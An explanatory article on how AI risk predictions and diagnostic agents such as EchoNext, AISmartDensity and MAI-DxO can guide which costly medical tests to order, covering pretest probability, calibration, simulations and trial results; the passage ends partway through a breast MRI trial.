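# Using AI Risk Predictions to Decide Which Expensive Diagnostic Tests to Order

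## How a risk estimate bears on the choice of a test

A clinical risk model uses information a hospital already has about a patient, such as age, blood results or a heart tracing, to estimate the chance that the patient has a particular disease. Hospitals can use the estimate to help decide who should have an expensive diagnostic test, such as an MRI, an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), a cardiac catheterization (in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart or its vessels) or a gene-expression test (which measures how active certain genes are in a sample). The model informs only the decision to test, not the diagnosis.

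In February 2025, a 45-year-old man came to an emergency department in New York City after four days of coughing and worsening breathlessness. He had recently been around wildfire smoke in California. His chest X-ray was clear, and a blood marker of heart injury was slightly raised. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap, routine recording of the heart's electrical activity, was abnormal but didn't point to a clear diagnosis. The doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. As part of a clinical trial, researchers there were running a model called EchoNext on patients' ECGs, and it rated him at high risk of structural heart disease, meaning damage to the heart's muscle, walls or valves. The team called him back for an echocardiogram a week later. His heart was pumping out only 10% of its blood with each contraction, according to The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious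 heart problem* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He had a rare genetic variant that caused the disease, and he received a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*.

The ECG was already in the record, so the prediction needed no new measurement. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led EchoNext's development, describes this in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Dr. Pierre Elias* as "opportunistic screening", meaning running models on existing data to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss. Prasad argues in *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper* that a breathless 45-year-old smoker with an abnormal ECG and a raised heart marker should have had an echocardiogram anyway. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, partly agreed. She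 told the New York Times that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have ordered the scan, but that the abnormal tracing is easy to overlook in a busy emergency room. On either view, the model caught something that a careful doctor could have caught. Elias founded the company that sells EchoNext, and the hospital has invested in it.

Elias told The Star that doctors cannot scan everyone with an abnormal ECG because there are so many such patients that it would "probably bankrupt healthcare". Someone therefore has to choose which patients to scan, and that choice depends on how likely each patient is to have disease.

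### Pretest probability and what a positive result means

Pretest probability is the chance that a patient has the disease, as judged before the test. Clinicians usually estimate it from the patient's symptoms and history and from how common the disease is among similar people. Mandell, in *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results*, stresses that it is a clinical judgement, not a precise measurement. A risk model estimates the same probability as a number.

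The number matters because it changes what the test result will mean. Two properties describe the test itself. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease who test negative. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 1,000 patients with a pretest probability of 2%, then to 1,000 patients with a pretest probability of 20%:

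| Per 1,000 patients tested | Pretest probability 2% | Pretest probability 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 200 |
| True positives | 18 | 180 |
| False positives | 98 | 80 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 18 of 116, or 15.5% | 180 of 260, or 69% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 2 of 884, or 0.2% | 20 of 740, or 2.7% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. In the 2% group, though, there are 980 people without the disease, and a 10% error rate among 980 people swamps the 18 true positives. The general formula, with *p* for the pretest probability, is Bayes' theorem:

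chance of disease after a positive result = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

Clinicians often get this calculation wrong. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 US primary care practitioners about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer for the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%. The right answer is 2%, because there are about 50 false positives for every true positive. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul and found the same median of 95%.

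Clinicians can misjudge the chance of disease before they order any test. Morgan and colleagues described a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal ECG and no risk factors, and asked how likely she was to have cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The median estimate was 10%, while the research evidence supports 1% to 4.4%. After a positive exercise stress test, the median rose to 70%, against an evidence range of 2% to 11%. About half of the respondents were still in residency. Fully trained physicians came closer on the pretest question, at 5%, but still put the chance at 60% after a positive stress test. These were answers to a survey scenario, so they don't show what the respondents would order in practice, but they suggest that many of them would learn something from a sound estimate of pretest probability.

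A risk model is a test with its own sensitivity and specificity, and its output becomes the pretest probability for the expensive test that follows. In the clearance documents that the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, published for EchoNext, the model's sensitivity for leaking heart valves was 58.2% and its specificity was 83.9%. In the validation data, 16.4% of patients had the condition, and of the patients the model flagged, 42.2% had it. The developer calculated that in a population where 5% have the condition, it would be present in 16.0% of flagged patients and 2.6% of the larger unflagged group. Doctors would then have to decide whether a 16% risk justifies an echocardiogram. The lower figures matter in practice because everyone in the validation data had both an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days, so doctors had already seen some reason to scan them. A model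 that reads every ECG in an emergency department will be used on healthier patients.

Yield is the share of tests that come back positive for the disease being tested for. In the table above, it is 11.6% in the 2% group and 26% in the 20% group, including false positives. Cardiologists treat the echocardiogram as the reference standard for structural heart disease, so a positive result nearly always means the patient has the disease. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* describes how EchoNext was run on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. The model marked more than 7,500 of them, about 9%, as high-risk. Roughly half of those patients then had the scan, and nearly three-quarters of the scans found structural heart disease, about double the usual yield according to NewYork-Presbyterian.

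High yield alone is not a good goal, because a department that scans only patients whose disease is already obvious will have a very high yield but miss most other patients with the disease. The three-quarters figure also leaves out flagged patients who were never scanned, and they may have been healthier than those who were.

### What makes a test expensive, and for whom it is worth it

Besides costing money, a test takes up scanner hours and the time of the staff who perform and read it, which other patients could have used. CT scans and catheterization expose patients to radiation. Invasive procedures can injure them. Mandell gives the example of a lung biopsy that collapses the lung. False positives lead to more tests, anxiety and sometimes treatment for a disease the patient does not have. By Mandell's calculation, a healthy person who has 12 different tests, each with 95% specificity,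 has a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Scans also reveal incidental findings, which are abnormalities that nobody was looking for. Many are harmless, but doctors often feel obliged to follow them up.

A test has a benefit to weigh against all this only if its result can change what happens next. In *Medical Testing Decisions*, Mandell imagines a four-year-old girl whose parents worry about a urinary infection, but whose doctor finds almost no sign of one and puts the chance at 5% at most. If the urine test catches every infection but is also positive in 10% of girls without one, testing 100 such girls would produce at most 5 true positives and about 10 false ones. The doctor would not treat the girl based on a positive result, because it would more likely be wrong than right, so there is no point in doing the test.

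Overtesting is testing a patient whose expected benefit is below the cost and harm of the test. Undertesting is failing to test a patient whose expected benefit is above them, and its harm is a late or missed diagnosis. *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care* (Duddy and Wong, 2018) notes that both can exist in the same healthcare system. Suppose that 100 of a department's patients warrant an echocardiogram this month and that it performs exactly 100, but only 60 go to patients who warrant one. The total is right, but the department has overtested 40 people and undertested 40 others. Cutting the number of scans would leave more sick patients without one, and adding scans without changing how doctors choose would produce more waste. Sorting patients better could help with both problems at once, and a risk model is a tool for sorting them.

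It is hard to tell whether any single order was a mistake. A normal scan does not prove overtesting, since four out of five patients with a 20% risk do not have the disease. Duddy and Wong point out that doctors can sometimes judge a testing decision only in hindsight, and in many cases not even then. Groups of orders are easier to judge. If a department's scans of low-risk patients almost never find anything that changes their care, the department is probably scanning too many of these patients.

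### Putting patients in order, and getting the number right

A model can be good at discrimination and bad at calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. Calibration is how closely its predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease.

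Suppose a well-calibrated model gives three patients risks of 2%, 10% and 20%, and a software error then doubles every prediction, to 4%, 20% and 40%. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so discrimination is as good as before, but the predictions are now poorly calibrated, which matters when anyone uses the numbers. A clinic with a decision threshold of 15% (the predicted risk above which it orders the test) would have ordered the test for one of the three patients and now orders it for two. If the patient whose true risk is 20% tests positive on the test in the table, a doctor who believes the 40% prediction will estimate the chance of disease at 86% when it is really 69%.

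Developers tend to report discrimination first, usually as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 50%. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that EchoNext reached 85.2% on data from the hospitals where it was developed. The doubling error would not have changed that figure. The same study also recalibrates a small version of the model for a different set of hospital records.

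### Prompting, withholding and ranking

Hospitals can put a prediction to three uses, and the same error does different damage in each.

Prompting means suggesting a test that the clinician would not otherwise have ordered, as happened with the man with the supposed asthma. When the model raises a false alarm, the patient gets a needless scan and whatever follows from it. When it misses a sick patient, she should still get the care she would have had without the model, provided that nobody takes the lack of an alert as evidence that she is well. The FDA cleared EchoNext for this use alone. The device identifies patients for follow-up, and its results "are not intended to rule-out" follow-up for anyone. The FDA's *Product Classification* has similar wording for software that detects coronary artery disease, which is meant to suggest the likelihood of disease "for further referral or diagnostic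 follow-up".

Withholding means advising against a test that the clinician would have ordered. *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage* describes a model developed to cut unnecessary referrals by predicting major abnormalities, using ECGs and same-day echocardiograms from 51,055 patients at a specialist heart centre. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80. If a hospital cancelled the echocardiogram of every patient whom the model classed as low-risk, it would spare 80 of every 100 patients without a major abnormality the scan. It would also turn away 20 of every 100 patients with one, who would otherwise have been scanned. If the hospital instead used an equally accurate model to prompt scans for patients whom no one planned to scan, it would pick out 80 of every 100 with a major abnormality and leave the other 20 no worse off than before. A hospital should therefore ask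 for much stronger evidence, especially of sensitivity, before it uses a model to cancel tests.

Ranking means deciding who goes first when there are not enough slots. With 100 referrals and 40 free appointments this week, capacity sets the cut-off, so only the order matters and doubling every risk estimate would do no harm. But if the model overstates risk only for patients whose ECGs came from one brand of machine, those patients will be placed too high on the list. Ranking can also lead to a scan being withheld without anyone deciding to withhold it, if patients at the bottom of the list wait so long that they never have it.

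These uses differ from interpreting a scan. Programs that look for tumours on a mammogram, or measure heart function on an echocardiogram, run after the test has been done and paid for. Their typical error is to misread an image, which a radiologist or cardiologist can look at again. EchoNext also reads a recording, but that recording is a cheap ECG, and the result informs the decision whether to do the costly echocardiogram. If EchoNext wrongly rates a patient as low risk and the echocardiogram is never done, there is no image to check, and the mistake may stay hidden.

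A model's effect also depends on what clinicians do with its suggestions. Overreliance, or automation bias, means following a tool's suggestion when one's own evidence should have led to a better decision. A doctor overrelies on the model if she orders an echocardiogram for a flagged patient although last month's scan was normal and nothing has changed since. She also overrelies on it if she skips the scan because the model did not flag a patient who has fainted and has a loud heart murmur. In the FDA documents, EchoNext's overall sensitivity for structural heart disease is 73.7%, so about one in four patients with the disease will get no flag.

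Overriding the tool's suggestion can also be a mistake. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that in a comparison on 3,200 ECG readings, cardiologists working alone correctly identified 64% of structural heart disease, and those with the model's help identified 69%. The model alone identified 77%, so the cardiologists with help would have found more disease if they had overruled it less often.

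## Four ways a model can arrive at a suggested test

EchoNext predicts a disease, and the suggestion to scan follows from that prediction. Other models predict which tests a specialist would order, what a particular test would show, or which of several tests would give the doctor the most information. Each design must be trained on different records and tends to make different kinds of mistakes.

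### Predicting the disease

In the simplest design, developers train a model on past patients with known diagnoses to estimate the chance of disease from cheap information, then pick a cut-off above which the clinic orders the test. EchoNext and AISmartDensity both follow this design. EchoNext uses an ECG, and AISmartDensity, which selects women for an extra breast MRI, uses a mammogram.

A single risk cut-off makes sense when doctors would never treat the disease without testing for it first. But sometimes doctors would treat a high-risk patient whatever the test showed. The test is then useful only for patients at intermediate risk, so the clinic needs two cut-offs. Patients below the lower one get neither test nor treatment, those above the upper one are treated without testing, and those in between are tested.

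Kjällquist, Tsiknakis and colleagues built a model of this kind for Prosigna, a gene-expression test for breast cancer (*Optimization of guidelines for Risk Of Recurrence/Prosigna testing*, 2025). Prosigna gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a cancer will return, and doctors use it to decide whether a woman needs chemotherapy after surgery. The researchers treated chemotherapy as needed only when the score was above 40. Their 348 patients were postmenopausal women in four Swedish regions with a hormone-sensitive type of cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. All had already had the test, so the researchers could check each prediction against a real score.

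The model uses four routine inputs: tumour size, tumour grade (how abnormal the cells look), progesterone receptor level, and Ki67, a marker of how many cells are dividing. The researchers trained three standard kinds of model on 243 of the women and averaged their predictions into one number between 0 and 1. The advice is to skip both the test and chemotherapy if the number is below 0.494, and to give chemotherapy without the test if it is above 0.622. The AUROC was 83% on the 105 women held out of training.

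| | Swedish guidelines, all 348 women | Model, 243 training women | Model, 105 held-back women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for Prosigna | 212 (61%) | 126 (52%) | 57 (54%) |
| Untested, treatment agrees with Prosigna | 112 | 101 | 43 |
| Untested, chemotherapy that Prosigna would not support | 21 | 14 | 4 |
| Untested, no chemotherapy although Prosigna would support it | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The published saving is 13.7% fewer tests, or 183 instead of 212, but that includes the 243 women whose results the researchers used to set the cut-offs. Among the other 105, the model selected 57 for testing, compared with about 64 if the guidelines had selected women at their overall rate. That is a small difference to base a policy on, but the simpler rules the researchers tried did worse. A rule from earlier trials, based on tumour size and grade, selects nobody for Prosigna and would leave 98 of the 348 women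 without chemotherapy that the test supports. A rule based on Ki67 alone would still test 301 of them.

In all these counts, a decision is right if it agrees with Prosigna, so the model is predicting a test result that stands in for the disease. Nobody yet knows how well the model predicts which cancers will return, because Sweden has recommended the test only since 2020. The reduction in testing also depends on which scores lead to chemotherapy, a choice no model can make. Guidance is unclear for women with scores of 41 to 60, who made up 41% of the group. When the researchers reserved chemotherapy for scores above 60 and retrained the model, the reduction rose from 13.7% to 31.2%.

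This design typically fails at the two ends of the scale, where no test follows to catch a wrong prediction. The Swedish model also gave more than half of the women scores between 0.494 and 0.622, so a slight difference in how a laboratory measures Ki67 could move many of them across a cut-off. The model was trained only on women whom doctors had chosen to test, most of them at intermediate risk, so it may do worse on everyone else (the problem of selective labels).

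### Predicting what a specialist would order

At Stanford's adult endocrinology clinic in 2017, patients waited an average of 67 days between referral and first visit, and 60% of first visits led only to orders for diagnostic tests. Noshad, Jankovic and Chen cite these figures in *Clinical Recommender Algorithms to Simulate Digital Specialty Consultations* as the reason for predicting the specialist's orders in advance. If the referring doctor ordered the tests, the specialist could start with the results. Training data is plentiful because every past visit shows what the specialist ordered, whether or not anyone reached a diagnosis.

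Ip (2022), in *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral*, describes a system for pediatric endocrinology modelled on Amazon's "customers who bought A also bought B". It works in four steps:

1. For every pair of items in the records of past patients, count how many had item A (a diagnosis, a drug or a laboratory result) and how many of those went on to have test B at the specialist visit. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of B given A. Of the children with low thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), for example, 42% went on to have a total tri-iodothyronine test, against 3% of all children referred.
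2. For a new patient, look up every item in the record from the past six months, which gives one ranked list of tests per item.
3. Combine the lists, giving more weight to items that are more relevant to endocrinology.
4. Suggest the top four tests, because specialists order four on average at a first visit.

Ip used 2,842 referrals from 2015 to 2019 to build the system and 582 from 2020 to test it. Of the suggested tests, 48% matched what the specialist ordered, and they covered 39% of all the specialist's orders. For a fixed list of the most common orders, these figures were 37% and 27%. The system's AUROC was 95%, compared with 88% for the fixed list, but this overstates the system's performance because most tests are very unlikely for any one child and therefore easy to rank low.

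The adult system uses neural networks trained on 6,511 patients. One network reads diagnoses and laboratory results, another reads the referring doctor's orders, and a third combines their predictions. The system's AUROC was 80%, and it did better than checklists drawn from practice guidelines. In one example, it suggested five tests for a patient referred for an overactive thyroid, two of which were among the six that the specialist ordered. One of the other three was hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test. Noshad and colleagues think it appeared because endocrinologists tend to look out for diabetes.

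Such a model copies specialists' habits, including wasteful ones. If specialists routinely order a scan that never changes treatment, the model will learn to suggest it, and each match will count as a success. The adult system also takes the specialist's identity as an input, because the clinic's directors said that colleagues preferred different tests for the same condition. Two patients with identical records can therefore get different suggestions if they are seeing different specialists. Noshad and colleagues accept that the suggestions reflect specialists' preferences and "are not necessarily correct or incorrect orders", though they say their earlier studies found that predicted orders largely agreed with guidelines and expert panels.

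Ip had 12 of the 14 pediatric endocrinologists at Stanford Children's Health review the suggested tests for three common reasons for referral and mark those they considered appropriate. For high TSH, at least 92% approved each of the top four suggestions. None approved the fifth or sixth, vitamin D and cortisol, which the system had ranked far below the others. For obesity, the second and third suggestions were thyroid tests, TSH and free thyroxine. The obesity guideline that Ip consulted supports neither, and only 75% of the specialists approved TSH and 42% free thyroxine.

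The survey identified some copied habits, but it is a weak check on the rest. The respondents work at the institution whose orders were used to train the system, so they were partly judging their own practice. They saw only the reason for referral. A specialist can also call a test appropriate without knowing whether it is worth its price, and Ip did no cost analysis.

A model that copies specialists is easier to justify when the problem is missing tests. The same endocrinologists estimated that only 37% to 49% of children arrived with the right initial tests done, depending on the reason for referral, and such a model could help there. But it can't reduce the specialists' own unnecessary testing unless the clinic removes the tests that its reviewers reject.

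### Predicting the test's result

A clinic may not need a test if a model can confidently predict its result. If the model is very confident that the test will find something, the clinic can instead order it at once. Researchers developed both ideas in studies from 2019 and 2022, before language models became common in medicine.

Xu, Hom and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests*, used the records of 191,506 inpatients at Stanford, the University of Michigan and the University of California, San Francisco. Over three years, Stanford's doctors repeated common tests 792,397 times within 24 hours of the previous test. For each test, the researchers trained models to predict whether the result would be normal, using only information available before the order, such as the previous result, recent vital signs and the team treating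 the patient. They set a cut-off, aiming for 95% of the results predicted to be normal to be normal. They planned to show doctors the prediction as they ordered, not to block the order.

| Per 100 orders at Stanford | Predicted normal | Abnormal results among these | All abnormal results | Share of abnormal results missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 16 | 1.1 | 57 | 2% |
| Troponin I (a marker of heart injury) | 57 | 4.0 | 33 | 12% |
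| Magnesium | 39 | 3.6 | 26 | 14% |
| Blood culture, aerobic and anaerobic | 92 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 84% |

The last row shows how this design typically fails. About 92% of these blood cultures are normal, so the model could be right in 93% of its "normal" predictions, close to the target, and still miss most of the patients who had bacteria in their blood. When abnormal results are rare, a hospital needs to check how many of them the model misses, because almost any model's "normal" predictions will usually be right. A test can also be worth doing even when its result is predictable. Xu and colleagues note that HIV and pregnancy tests usually have predictable results, but hospitals do them because missing a positive result is so serious.

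Models of this kind can also lose accuracy at another hospital. Most of Stanford's models for common blood components kept an AUROC of at least 85% at the other two centers, but the one for albumin, a blood protein, fell from 92% at Stanford to 73% at Michigan. At Michigan, 57% of albumin results were normal, compared with 16% at Stanford. A model can also lose information if doctors respond to its predictions by ordering fewer tests, because past ordering is one of its most useful inputs. The researchers recommended retraining the models continuously.

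*Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care* (Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2022) examines using confident positive predictions to order tests without waiting for a doctor. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, children typically waited 165 minutes after the triage nurse's assessment for a doctor to order a test. The researchers used 77,219 visits to develop models for six tests, including urine dipsticks, forearm X-rays and abdominal ultrasound. Each model uses the child's vital signs, symptoms and triage notes to predict a diagnosis that the test would confirm, such as a broken forearm. If the predicted probability is above a high cut-off, the computer orders the test. Every other child waits for a doctor as usual, so a child the model misses is no worse off than without it.

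A cut-off high enough for automatic orders misses most patients who need the test. The urine model's orders were right 91% of the time, but it picked out only 30% of the children who needed the test, or about 2,900 a year. For abdominal ultrasound, the figures were 86% and 10%. Children had at least one of the six tests in 22.3% of visits, and the researchers say the system could streamline care in that share of visits. But applying each model's rate to the year's visits gives about 5,900 correct automatic orders, in at most 8% of visits.

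Singh and colleagues predicted diagnoses instead of orders to avoid copying differences between doctors. Their scoring still depended partly on doctors' habits, because it counted an automatic order as correct if the child had the diagnosis or if a doctor had ordered the test. An automatic order for a needless test therefore counted as correct if a doctor had also ordered it.

Both studies used only past records, and Singh and colleagues named a clinical trial as a later step. Since then, much of the research has moved from judging one test at a time to choosing between tests, increasingly with language models that read each result before picking the next test.

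### Choosing the next test

Doctors rarely order everything at once. They order a test, look at the result and decide what to do next. A model that does the same needs a way to compare tests, and the usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which a test's result will reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. For a disease with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

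The doctor's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is highest at 1 bit, when the probability of disease is 50%, and 0 when she is certain. A test's expected information gain is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty after it, weighting each possible result by its probability.

Take a patient with a 50% chance of disease and two available tests. A blood test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a scan has 95% of each:

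| | Blood test | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $3,000 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 20% | 5% |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.72 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Gain per $1,000 | 1.39 bits | 0.24 bits |

The scan gives more information, but the blood test gives nearly six times as much per dollar, so a model that ranks tests by gain per dollar starts with the blood test. Whether that is wise depends on what the doctor will do with the result. If she will treat at 80% and send the patient home at 20%, the blood test is enough and saves $2,800. If she will treat only above 90% and rule the disease out only below 10%, she needs the scan whatever the blood test shows, and the $200 is wasted. A model that chooses tests in sequence therefore has to consider the treatment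 decision as well as the price and information of each test.

iCARE, which Setiawan, Wiranto and colleagues (2025) present in *Individualized machine-learning-based clinical assessment recommendation system*, is a simple version that doesn't calculate information gain directly. For each new patient, it compares the information already available with a pool of past cases and gives the most similar cases the most weight. It trains a small model on the weighted cases and measures how much each piece of information contributes to that model's predictions. It then recommends whichever important piece the new patient lacks.

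The researchers tested iCARE on a diabetes dataset of 520 people, starting from age, sex and obesity. A method that gave everyone the same recommendation usually suggested asking about excessive thirst. iCARE recommended asking about frequent urination for 68% of patients and thirst for the other 32%, and accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. On records of 299 heart failure patients, iCARE brought no clear benefit. Personal recommendations help only when different patients need different tests and the available information shows who needs which. iCARE also has no term for cost, and it needs past cases with results for every test. Few hospitals will have such cases for an expensive test, because doctors order it for only some patients.

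*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces sequential diagnosis by computer to a 1968 system for kidney disease. Such systems never spread widely because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease. A language model can produce its own estimates, though these are not calculated from patient records.

MAI-DxO, a system from Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After each round, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.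 In one version, the panel also sees the estimated cost of its orders and can cancel them.

The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. A second language model with access to the full case file answered questions and supplied test results.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
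| 21 physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel mainly saved money, since o3 alone was already nearly as accurate. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain MRI and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO generated a question about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and spent $795.

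The physicians in the comparison were generalists who could not look anything up, which makes the result less impressive. A more serious weakness for judging overtesting is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The researchers therefore could not measure false positives, and the results don't show how often MAI-DxO would order expensive tests for people who need none.

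*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026. In this version, MAI-DxO solved 83% of the cases, while physicians solved 22% without references and 36% when they could use textbooks and search the web, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On records from a US emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The panel's gains depend heavily on the underlying model and are limited in emergencies, according to Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that these were simulations and did not establish how the system affects patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to test the system in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

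In a harsher test published in November 2026, *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues turned 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain into a simulation in which an agent (a language model that acts step by step) pays for each test. They ran ten models on 400 of the visits, all of them models that anyone can download and none of them among the strongest commercial ones. The best was right about half the time, which the researchers still considered enough to conclude that newer models can beat physicians at the same task. But every model missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses, such as heart attacks and blood clots in the lung.

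Low spending did not indicate good judgement. The most accurate agent was also the cheapest, at a median of $105 per patient, but it missed 30% of the time-critical diagnoses. The agent with the fewest such misses spent $374, while another spent $326 and missed 45%. Sequential agents typically fail by stopping too soon or by ordering the same thing repeatedly. Wu and colleagues listed frequent repetition among the models' main problems and had to cap each case at 20 steps.

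The two simulations also differ in how they handle a test the real patient never had. Microsoft's simulation generates a plausible result, so an agent can take a different path from the original doctors, but part of the evidence is fictional. The chest-pain simulation charges for the test and returns nothing. All its evidence is real, but an agent that chooses a better test than the original doctors did gets no credit for it.

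Researchers disagree about whether a panel of simulated doctors is the best way to save money. *CDPR* (2026) reports that a small model trained by trial and error to order tests was more accurate on average than panels of language models. It also cost less, because each round of a panel's discussion tended to produce requests for more confirmatory tests. Microsoft's panel did cut costs, but it was compared with the same model working alone, and one member's job was to object to spending, so the two results could both be true. Comparing dollar figures across studies is risky because the prices come from different sources. Microsoft mostly used one US health system's price list, Wu and colleagues used Medicare rates, and *GraphDx* (2026) used a language model's estimates.

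A hospital would also have to check what such an agent does. MAI-DxO can request anything in free text, and *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) criticizes this as harder to audit than choosing from a fixed list of tests. With a fixed list, the agent couldn't ask the question about hand sanitizer, but the hospital could track how often it ordered each test and what the test found.

### Matching the design to the clinic

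Disease prediction with a single cut-off suits cardiology well, since the ECG is routine and the echocardiogram is the reference standard for structural disease. A sequential model is a better fit for acute chest pain, where the evidence changes over hours as troponin rises or the ECG evolves. However, the agents that Wu and colleagues tested missed at least 24% of time-critical diagnoses, so they should at most suggest tests to a doctor who is already deciding what to order.

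Breast imaging also suits disease prediction, since every woman screened has a mammogram and the main question is who should have the extra MRI. MRI slots are scarce, so the clinic may use the scores mostly to rank patients. A predicted normal result would be a poor reason to cancel an MRI, because few screened women have cancer and a model could be right about nearly all women while missing most of the cancers. The same problem occurred with blood cultures.

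Two cut-offs make sense for gene-expression tests in oncology when doctors have a clear default treatment at both ends of the risk scale. A clinic outside Sweden would first have to check the cut-offs on its own patients and laboratory's Ki67 measurements.

The case for choosing tests in sequence is strongest in memory clinics, because their tests range from a short questionnaire to brain scans and lumbar punctures. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) describes a planner for this setting. It treats normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease as steps on a scale, and at each point it compares the value of another test with the value of diagnosing now, given the costs and the tests available. A clinic training such a system on its own records would find that few patients have had every test.

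Genetics is the hardest to place. Most genetic disorders are too rare for a hospital to train a model for each one, but it may have enough past orders from its geneticists to train a model that predicts what they would order. Those predictions could help referring doctors get the right test started before the appointment. Copying doctors' habits is riskier here because the tests are expensive and change quickly, and a model trained on orders from five years ago will keep suggesting the tests used then.

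## What trials found when predictions directed testing

Researchers have tried most of these designs only on past records or simulated patients. Such studies can measure a model's accuracy, but they can't show whether doctors will order the tests it suggests or whether patients do better as a result. Answering those questions takes a randomized trial, which assigns the tool by chance so that any difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. The existing trials mostly concern disease prediction with a single cut-off.

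### An extra MRI after a normal mammogram

The main findings of ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, appeared in the *Lancet* in November 2026. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every two years, and at this hospital two radiologists read each one. Some cancers still go unnoticed and cause symptoms before the next appointment. These interval cancers tend to be aggressive. MRI finds many of the tumours that mammograms miss, but it is too expensive and scarce to offer to everyone.

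AISmartDensity picks out the women most likely to have a missed cancer. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, describe how it scores a mammogram with three neural networks:

- The first estimates the woman's underlying risk. Its developers trained it on images of women without cancer, to separate those likely to get a diagnosis within five years from those who would stay healthy.
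- The second estimates masking, or how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour. It learned from radiologists' judgements of how hard normal mammograms were to read.
- The third looks for signs of a cancer that is already there. The researchers combined its output with that of a similar commercial program.

The software puts the three scores on a common scale, combines them and adjusts for age. The result is not a probability, so a clinic can't compare it directly with a decision threshold such as 5%. The researchers instead chose a cut-off of 1.97, which had selected the top 8% of women in their development data. In the interim report, this cut-off selected 4,103 of 59,354 women with mammograms (6.9%). *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) gives the final figures as 4,555 of 59,810 women with normal mammograms (7.6%).

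According to the interim report, the hospital invited 3,821 of the high-scoring women, and 1,315 (34%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to an MRI and 652 to ordinary screening alone. In the MRI group, 559 women had the scan and 104 declined it.

The main outcome was early detection failure, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a rate over 27 months of 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group, or about 3 women and 17 women. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but a few more or fewer cases would change the fivefold ratio a lot. Most of the gap came from interval cancers, which were lower by 19.4 per 1,000 in the MRI group.

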